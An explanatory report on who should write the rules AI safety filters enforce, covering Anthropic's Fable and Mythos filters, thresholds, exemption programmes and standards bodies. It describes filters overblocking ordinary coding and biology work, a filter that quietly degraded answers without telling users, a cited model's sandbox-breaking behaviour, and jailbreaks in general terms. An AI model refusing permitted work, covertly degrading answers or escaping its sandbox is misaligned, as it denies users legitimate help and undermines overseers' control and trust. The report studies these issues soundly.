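# Who should write the policies that AI safety filters enforce

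## What does an AI safety filter enforce, and who could write it?

A safety filter is an automated system that checks the requests people send to an AI model, or the answers the model gives, and blocks, reroutes or flags some of them. Each filter enforces a filter policy, which is a set of written rules on what the filter should stop, what it should let through, and for whom. The company that runs the model normally writes those rules. Private standards bodies and government agencies write comparable rules for many other products, and either could write filter policies too.

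The AI company Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which differ in their filters (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong filters on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic released the first version, Fable 5, in June 2026 and has since published its cybersecurity policy in some detail.

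### From written rules to a blocked request

A filter policy starts as ordinary prose, and a machine has to apply it to every request. One way to do this is to train a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories. Staff collect or generate sample requests, label each one as allowed or disallowed under the policy, and train the classifier on the labelled set. Fable's biology filter works this way. Anthropic calls the written rules the classifier's "constitution". When it rewrote them in summer 2026, it made new training data from the new text and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The other way is to give the policy to a language model as instructions and have it judge each request. A change of wording then takes effect without retraining.

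Either method can produce a score, which can be read as the estimated probability that the request breaks the policy. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter acts on anything that scores above it. With a threshold of 1%, a request that scores 2% triggers the filter even though it is 98% likely to be harmless. The filter can also check the model's answer, so a request that looks innocent may still trigger it once the model starts to answer.

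Filters sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) and let harmful ones through (false negatives). Some users deliberately look for false negatives, using unusual prompts known as jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company therefore treats the filter as one layer of protection among several, alongside training the model to decline dangerous requests and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards.

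A filter's labelled examples and threshold shape what users experience as much as the policy's text does, but outsiders can normally see only the text. Anthropic's published cybersecurity policy, for example, includes a diagram of where the boundary lies but gives no figure for the threshold. A committee or agency that wrote only the text would leave much of the decision about what to enforce to whoever trains and tunes the classifier.

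### Content gates and capability gates

A content gate limits what a model may say or depict. One example is a filter that stops an image generator from producing sexual images of children. The output itself is harmful, and legislators have often already set the limits. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that copyright law and rules on child sexual abuse material can require developers to control what goes into their systems and what comes out. Other content gates, such as those on hate speech or election falsehoods, cover subjects on which people's values and countries' laws differ.

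A capability gate limits dangerous help. Fable's biology filter exists because Anthropic judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant "uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The harm depends on what the user does next, because this kind of knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The same answer may serve medicine. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

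Whoever writes a capability gate needs to know what the model can do, what rival tools can do and how attackers work. AI companies and national security agencies probably have much of that knowledge. Writing a content gate requires far less of it, but does require some legitimacy to settle disputes about values. A body suited to writing one kind of gate may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

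### Five decisions in one policy

Whoever writes a filter policy has to decide which harms it covers, where the boundary cases fall, how to trade false positives against false negatives, who is exempt, and what happens after a block. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for Fable 5, published in July 2026, specifies which harms are covered and where the boundary cases fall, and describes the trade-off in words, while other documents cover the rest.

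The policy covers malware, break-ins, sabotage and data theft. It leaves out cheating in games, web scraping, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and fraud and scams that involve no malware. Separate filters catch some of these, and the company does not consider others harmful. If a consumer protection agency had written the policy, it might well have started with fraud.

The policy sorts boundary cases into four categories. These categories refer to vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, and exploits, which are code that uses those flaws.

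| Category | Examples | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out | Aims to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system, ideally with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Blocks, until the company has better ways to limit access to known good users |
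| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allows many requests and still blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Aims to allow everything; blocks are likely to be false positives |

An activity falls in the prohibited category if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, but prohibits them anyway because they do great harm and are common in real attacks. Whether high-risk dual-use work is allowed depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. A classifier that reads a request has little means of checking either.

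The rule on vulnerabilities is odd because its boundary depends on other companies' products. Under the July policy, Fable 5 could look for flaws that many other models can find, and the filter was meant to stop it from finding those that only Fable could. As rivals improve, the rule permits more even if its text stays the same. Anthropic then changed the rule itself. Starting with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, any user may search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

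A safety margin trades one kind of error for the other. The filter deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said it expected the false positives to frustrate users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. A classifier Anthropic added later in June stopped one reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

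Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60%. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. The drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this, because blocks would fall if the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but also if somebody narrowed the margin. False positives can even fall when the margin widens. Anthropic widened it for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and still recorded fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

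Exemptions run through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has offered three levels of looser filtering:

- Defense Access is for work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

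Some activities are prohibited at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference. Applicants prove who they are with identity documents or business registration, and offensive testers also provide evidence such as professional certifications. This evidence serves as a proxy for intent. François and colleagues observe that intent is often difficult to discern and may change over time.

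The last decision is what the user sees after a block. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Users of Fable 5 were told when this happened, but a filter on requests about building frontier language models at first made the answers less effective without telling anyone. After an outcry, Anthropic made that filter visible too and apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). The developer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change but added that it would be much better to drop the category altogether, an objection to what the policy covers that notifying users does not address.

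### The threshold is a value judgement

Suppose that a missed harm costs H and a wrongful block costs B, and that the classifier's score p is an accurate estimate of the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because the block is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

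pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block (H = 100B), the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad (H = 1,000B), the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The filter should therefore pass a request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful under the first valuation and block it under the second, even though the classifier and the evidence are the same. The decisions differ only because of someone's judgment about how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one missed harm, and engineering skill does not supply that number.

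Other parts of the policy affect B and H. If a weaker model answers after a block, the user loses less, so B is smaller and the threshold drops. Halving B in the first case lowers the threshold from about 1% to about 0.5%. H should count only the harm that the block prevents. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, the block prevents little harm, so H is smaller and the threshold rises. The Fable 5 rule on vulnerabilities that other models can find is based on this reasoning.

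Harmful requests are also rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose a hypothetical filter receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests and misses one. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 101 for every harmful request it stops.

Whether the filter is worth using depends again on H and B. Compared with having no filter, it prevents 99H of harm but adds 9,999B. If H = 100B, it does slightly more harm than good, by 99B, but if H = 1,000B, it does far more good than harm, by 89,001B. Two reasonable people who weigh H and B differently could therefore disagree about whether to switch the filter on, even with the same test results.

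The two kinds of error also harm different people. Wrongful blocks annoy customers, which can lose the company business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the founder of a firm that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A successful cyberattack or a biological weapon would mostly hurt people who had never used the model and so couldn't put pressure on the company by cancelling an account.

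### Why no filter can be perfect in general

A better classifier eases this trade-off, but for some policies no classifier can end it, as Amer, Kinczel and Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026). A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the right verdict on whether it breaks the policy.

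An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. Conversely, someone with an exact filter can check any text by searching through prompts and random settings until the model produces that text, and then seeing whether the filter blocks it. The search must eventually succeed because the model can produce every text. This procedure is an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact filter. Any filter that catches everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many texts that the policy permits.

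A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. No algorithm can do this for a ban on programs that would carry out some harmful action when run, for much the same reason that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Cybersecurity policies contain many rules about what code does when it runs.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has limits. Real models stop at a maximum length, and an exact filter exists in principle for outputs of bounded length, although no single algorithm can construct it for every length. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum average error, since a filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that hardly anyone will ever produce. And a monitor that sees every step of a running program, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on specified actions without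 error.

A low average error is less reassuring when attackers choose the requests. Let α be the chance that a given user is an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the minimum loss if that happens. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however well the filter performs on ordinary requests.

The paper therefore advises policy writers to replace a rule that a system must never produce some kind of harmful output with a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. They have to choose where the trade-off falls and should be open about that choice. The paper adds that even flawless enforcement would not show that the policy was right, because withholding information can also do harm. A filter could apply the July rule on vulnerabilities perfectly and still leave a hospital unaware of a serious flaw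 in its software.

### Three possible authors

AI companies write the policies now. They have the test results, see what their filters block, and can retrain a classifier without asking anyone's permission, but they also sell the product that the policy restricts.

A consensus standards body is a private organisation whose committees of interested parties write technical standards by agreement, under rules on openness, balance and appeal. Its standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and calls it a consensus framework. But these companies chose one another, so they are not a consensus standards body, and their scale rates the failures of filters without specifying what filters should block.

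A US government agency would normally use notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule that courts can review. The rule binds every company within its scope. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Officials can also act on filters without writing a rule, as they did in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

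### Four tests for an author

Speed is how quickly a revised policy takes effect after the models or the threats change. Between 9 June and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released three versions of Fable, changed its rule on vulnerability searches and retrained its filters more than once. A policy author who needed a year for each revision would have been writing rules for a model that most customers no longer used.

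Capture means steering rule-making towards the interests of the regulated industry, or some of its firms, and away from the public's. A company that writes its own policy can favour its own interests without capturing anyone, so what matters is how far those interests diverge from the public's. The filter on frontier model development is an awkward case because it hinders would-be competitors, among others. Anthropic told Fortune that the filter avoids speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms of use. The filter could do both, so an outsider would want to see the reasoning behind it.

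A rule's author is accountable when they have to explain the rule to people who can demand a correction or impose a consequence. Publishing a policy provides only part of this accountability, because readers may have no power to change the policy. For example, a security researcher rejected by the Cyber Verification Program can reapply to the same company after seven days. That company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

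Legitimacy can mean either the right to make a rule or the belief, among those bound by the rule, that its author has that right. Surveys can measure the belief but cannot establish the right. An agency acting within its statute may have the right while much of the public distrusts it. A company may have its users' trust although nobody gave it authority over the people a missed attack would hurt.

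## How do AI companies write the policies for their own filters?

An AI company's filter policies come under several broader documents. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A constitution or model specification describes how the model should behave. A frontier safety framework sets the capability level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Each classifier has its own, much narrower rules.

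Company employees write all of these policies. Anthropic's Safeguards team develops policies, influences model training, tests models for harmful outputs and enforces the policies in real time. The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

### From the contract to the classifier

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is part of the customer's contract, and a company can limit or close the account of anyone who breaks it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) contrasts these policies with "model behavior policies", which apply to the model instead of the user and are generally broader. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users from generating rude text. Anthropic's model behavior policy is Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Both companies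 apply them mainly through training. Claude's constitution is separate from the "constitution" of the biology classifier, which covers only one subject.

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the company tested how much the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The tests included attempts by experts to elicit dangerous help and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the framework's next risk tier, so the company kept the same safeguards. A framework like this determines whether biology needs a strong filter, but not whether that filter should let through a question about snake venom.

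A company can set different classifier rules for different models. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic set looser cybersecurity filters on Claude Opus 5, which is worse than Mythos 5 at developing exploits, and that it expected them to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

A company's filters don't always match its usage policy. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says that the filters on those models block requests that "may indicate" prohibited or high-risk activity under the Usage Policy. In April 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton asked Anthropic's coding agent about new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes to code. The agent replied that the request appeared to violate the Usage Policy (Helton 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative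 Cyber Content*). Attackers can hide malicious code in git hooks, which may explain the block, but the question was ordinary, and a customer who had read only the Usage Policy would not have expected the filter to block it.

### Usage policies in 2024 and since

Klyman collected the acceptable use policies that 30 developers had in place in April 2024 and coded them line by line. Together, the policies prohibited 127 kinds of use. Anthropic's policy listed the most (69), OpenAI's and Cohere's listed 46 each, and the start-up Writer's listed 14. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. The counts partly reflect drafting style, because Klyman recorded a category only where the wording was nearly identical. A company that banned all illegal activity in one line would have a lower count than one that listed a dozen crimes.

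Klyman concluded that developers alone decided what counted as acceptable use and rarely explained how they enforced their decisions. Some developers also used their acceptable use policies to keep competitors from using their models. Strict enforcement could shut out researchers studying the models' risks.

The 2024 policies mostly listed kinds of content, while the most elaborate filters of 2026 restrict access to cybersecurity and biology capabilities. Companies now enforce many of their rules before the user sees an answer, whereas they used to rely more on closing accounts afterwards. Anthropic has published the boundary cases for one of its filters. It also no longer decides entirely alone who gets an exemption, because the US government helps it review some applications.

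Restrictions that hinder competitors remain in place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with filters on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic justifies the distillation filter by saying that somebody could release the copy without safeguards. That risk is real, but the filter also protects the company's product, as did its once-hidden limits on requests about AI research.

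### Four companies' documents

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published usage policies and frontier safety frameworks. They differ more in how much they disclose about their models' intended behaviour and the rules their filters apply.

| Company | Usage policy | Behaviour policy | Frontier safety framework | Filter rules that outsiders can read or edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage Policy | Claude's constitution | Responsible Scaling Policy | Cybersecurity policy; an outline of the biology rules |
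| OpenAI | Usage Policies | Model Spec | Preparedness Framework | An open filter that takes the user's own policy |
| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Short guidelines for the Gemini app | Frontier Safety Framework | An open filter with published definitions of harm |
| Meta | Acceptable use policies in its Llama licences | Internal standards | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | An open filter with an editable list of harms |

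OpenAI and Meta used different triggers in their 2025 frameworks. Under OpenAI's, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Meta started from specific catastrophic scenarios and asked whether the model would uniquely enable someone to carry them out. A model that only matched what rivals already offered could therefore pass Meta's test more easily than OpenAI's.

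Meta has also relied more heavily on its licences. A company can reroute requests when it runs a model on its own servers, but not when other people download the model and run it themselves. By 2024, Klyman notes, more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 licence and therefore Meta's list of prohibited uses. Meta had no filter between most of those models and their users.

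In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Several departments had approved a rule that outsiders immediately recognised as indefensible, which is a good argument for publishing such rules.

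### Filters that take the customer's own policy

Some filters let the businesses that use them write the policy. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Its instructions include the list of harms, so a business can add, remove or redefine categories. Harm definitions are also given in the instructions for Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024.

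OpenAI went further in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no built-in list. The business supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the model gives a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. A video game forum could write a policy against discussing cheats, a subject that Anthropic's cybersecurity policy leaves out. If the model flagged harmless jokes under that policy, the forum could reword it and recheck the posts the same day.

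This flexibility sacrifices some accuracy and speed. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every message takes more time and computing power. The quality of the policy also matters more, because there are no labelled examples to clarify a vague sentence.

Such filters suit content gates, where a children's education service and a crime fiction site have good reasons to want different rules. They are much less suited to capability gates, because few businesses know which steps in making a pathogen are hard to find elsewhere, and someone who wants to misuse an open model can run it without the filter. A business that builds on a hosted model such as Fable can add its own filter to the developer's, but this only makes the combined policy stricter.

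### Do models follow the rules they state?

If the written rules are private, an outsider might ask the model what they are. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, April 2026) tested how well models' answers predict their behaviour. It covered four models that were already old by then: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Meta's Llama 3.3.

Mittal asked each model five questions about each of 45 categories of harm, including when it would refuse, when it would help, and whether a fictional or professional setting made a difference. Another model sorted the answers into absolute refusals, rules with exceptions, and statements too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models test requests in fresh conversations and calculated how often each model followed its stated rules.

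| Model | Categories where it claimed to refuse everything | Average match between rule and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 45 | 25% |

In most of the mismatches, a model claimed to refuse every request of some kind, then helped with one. o4-mini's score, the best of the four, is less impressive than it looks because it excludes 13 categories for which the model gave no testable rule. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories.

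The scores probably exaggerate the problem. Mittal used 450 plainly harmful requests and 9,000 reworded versions of them, so the results mostly measure how well a model handles rewording. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals and 23% of the reworded versions. Some of the rewordings are translations or ciphers, and the study first checked for refusals by searching for 48 set phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have counted a refusal in another language as help. Mittal also describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the models tested, although it is one of the four.

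Mittal tested rules that each model generated when asked, not rules written by a company. The study did not compare them with any published policy or examine a separate classifier. Still, it gives good reason not to treat a model's description of its own rules as a substitute for the written policy. Developers can check a classifier against the text they used to train it, and outsiders could too if they had that text.

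### How Anthropic rewrote its biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone, including people with no interest in biology, for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses it wanted to allow, and asked internal and external experts for feedback. Before deploying the retrained classifier, it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests. It announced the result on 7 August, just over eight weeks after the launch.

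Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. The filter still caught requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic reported that the update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% across its products. In September it gave the same figure for a narrower measure, reporting in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the filters fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

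These two descriptions can give different results. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks a day, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on professional research. Cutting all fallbacks by 85% would leave 150. Cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 235 (135 elementary and 100 professional), a total reduction of 76.5%. The gap would be small if professional requests were rare, but Anthropic gave no breakdown.

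Neither figure shows how many harmful requests the classifiers miss. To measure that, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and report the share that each let through. "Generally trigger" could describe a filter that catches 99% of these requests or one that catches 90%. The company had published a figure of this kind in June for one jailbreak of its cybersecurity filter. An overall miss rate for biology would show whether the extra convenience had reduced protection, while revealing little about how to get past the filter.

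The drafting was also largely private. Anthropic did not name the experts in its announcement or say which of their suggestions it rejected, and it described the new constitution without reproducing it. It also did not mention any outside body with the power to veto the draft. AI companies have sometimes asked the public how their models should behave, but Anthropic mentioned consulting only experts for this revision.

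Anthropic's cybersecurity figure is also hard to interpret because it doesn't separate the effect of a new rule from that of better classification. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because of the new rule on vulnerability searches. That rule made it an error in September to block some searches that the filters had been right to block in July.

### Who gets an exemption, and who decides

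Exemptions matter because the standard filters stop a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the filters on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. OpenAI demonstrated the effect of an exemption with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit the flaw but could offer defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it built a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it.

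The companies do most of the vetting themselves. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its Cyber Verification Program within seven business days, and places each organisation in the highest tier it qualifies for. It considers whether the work is defensive, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and what security controls the applicant has. Approved users must still follow the Usage Policy, and they need separate permission to use their access on a customer's systems.

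Other criteria are closer to foreign policy. Anthropic considers the laws of the place where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Governments make similar judgements when they license exports, with advice from diplomats and intelligence agencies. Anthropic makes these decisions alone except in the top tier, where the US government joins the review.

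Biologists have waited longer than security professionals. In late August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants get filters designed for professional research, and all other filters stay in place.

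OpenAI limits its biology programme to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company considers biosafety and security controls before granting access, and acknowledges that its standard filters can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A small laboratory without a service agreement is ineligible, even if it has a good biosafety record.

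A company can grant an exemption without giving anyone direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. Customers of its Claude Security product receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches but can't ask the underlying Mythos model to write an exploit. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI has a partner programme through which vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers' systems. These arrangements let companies help many defenders while vetting relatively few, though the defenders can only do the tasks built into the product.

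### The case for company authorship

The strongest reason to let companies write filter policies is that they know the systems. Anthropic could test Mythos 5.1 with its cybersecurity filters switched off before its general release. It knew which tasks the model could do, which of those its older models could do almost as well, and what a user would lose by falling back to an older model. Someone writing the policy without that information would have to guess how much harm would come from blocking too little or too much.

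Companies can also see how people use their models. A developer can look at a sample of questions about toxins and find that most come from students and worried parents, while a committee might spend months debating whether such questions are suspicious. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires the same kind of retention.

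Before adopting a rule, a developer can run a draft classifier on requests it has already labelled, see which verdicts change, and rewrite the rule if the changes are wrong. After release, it can count fallbacks and commission attacks on the filter. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic hired two outside organisations and used automated tests by the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most serious category. The biology rewrite shows the benefit of such testing, because a cautious first draft became much less disruptive within one summer.

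All of this is a good reason to give companies a large part in the drafting, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision, since they could share much of what they know. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave US and UK government testers access to its systems at several stages of development. It also credits governments with deep expertise in national security, which companies have to acquire.

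The advantage in data also has limits. A developer sees only its own traffic, so Anthropic can no longer observe an attacker who switches from Claude to another model. It may soon see much less of its large customers' traffic too. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in autumn 2026, customers store their prompts and answers on cloud systems they control. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review.

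## How would a private standards body write a filter policy?

AI companies, security firms and users each know part of what a good filter policy needs. A standards committee could combine their knowledge, under published rules on who takes part, how members vote and how the committee handles objections. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write international standards on AI. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards and approves the results as American National Standards.

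### From proposal to published standard

Suppose that a national standards body wants an international standard on what cybersecurity filters should block. It sends a proposal to the relevant committee, nominates a project leader and, if it can, attaches a first draft. The committee then follows a rulebook that ISO (2026) announced in May, the first to apply in full to both ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC (2026) set out these stages:

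| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of votes, plus experts from at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
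| Committee draft | Members comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of committee members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again, if the text has changed technically | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry |
| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks | Nothing further |

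The first vote, one round of comments and the enquiry take 32 weeks with the default periods. A committee could cut this to 20 weeks by shortening the first vote and skipping the round of comments on the committee draft, but it would still have to write the text and respond to every comment it received. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

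A committee can also publish a lesser document, called a Publicly Available Specification, if a simple majority approves it in a single eight-week ballot. The specification expires after six years unless the committee converts it into something more permanent. It might suit a first attempt at a filter policy better than a full standard.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are shortening their procedure. Under their *Improving the EN Development Process*, most votes on new projects and the final vote will each last four weeks from late 2026. From early 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry without technical changes will normally go straight to publication. They have also approved a type of document that is faster to produce, the European Agile Specification.

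In the United States, a standards project starts with a public notice. Anyone who objects within 30 days that the proposed standard would duplicate or conflict with an existing one can force a formal discussion of whether the new one is needed. The public can later comment on the draft. ANSI (2025) requires the standards developer to try to resolve each relevant objection and to tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, the voters see it and can change their votes. ANSI confirmed in February 2026 that these requirements remain unchanged.

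An ISO or IEC committee has to review a new standard within five years of publication, and can then confirm it for up to 12 years at a time. ANSI withdraws a standard that nobody has revised or reaffirmed within ten years. Committees can start a revision at any time. ISO and IEC also allow a "maintenance agency" to update a document that needs frequent changes. A filter standard could keep its main categories stable and let such an agency update, for example, the list of vulnerabilities that widely available tools can find.

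### Who sits, who votes and who pays

In the joint ISO and IEC committees, each participating country has one vote. Anthropic or Google could not vote on a filter standard, but a national standards body could appoint one of their engineers to the working group that writes it. These experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the body that appointed them. Non-profit associations with an international membership can apply for liaison status, which lets them comment and sometimes propose projects, but not vote. CEN and CENELEC also work through national delegations, whose views must take account of all affected interests in their country.

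ANSI's system lets companies, organisations and individuals vote directly. Anyone with a direct and material interest may participate, and the standards developer cannot require voters to join an organisation first. Under ANSI's traditional test for balance, no single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the voters on a safety standard, or a majority on other standards.

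Which of those limits applies could determine how much control AI developers have over a filter policy. Take a committee of 21 that needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, to approve a text. If the filter policy counts as a safety standard, developers can hold at most seven seats, so they need at least one ally to block it. If it doesn't, they can hold ten seats and block it alone. Either way, they need support from others to pass a text.

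Participants mostly pay for their own time and travel, though meeting hosts aren't allowed to charge them a fee. National bodies' dues provide most of the money for the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva. A large AI company can easily spare an engineer for a three-year project, but a charity that helps victims of online fraud probably can't. ISO and IEC own the copyright in their standards and sell copies.

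Outsiders can learn only part of how a committee reached its decision. ISO and IEC bar journalists from meetings and forbid participants from commenting publicly on what others said there. ANSI does require standards developers to disclose, on request, who the voters are, whom they represent and their interest category.

A government laboratory can also run this kind of procedure. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) describes how an information technology laboratory in the US Commerce Department canvasses interested parties for evidence of consensus. The laboratory must follow ANSI's rules.

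### What counts as consensus

An ISO and IEC guide defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't have to reach unanimity. CEN and CENELEC take their general vocabulary from the same guide. Their chairs first seek a unanimous decision, then consensus, and can use a majority vote if both fail. ANSI similarly defines consensus as substantial agreement, which means more than a simple majority but not necessarily everyone. A typical ANSI voting rule requires most members to vote and two-thirds of those voting for or against to approve.

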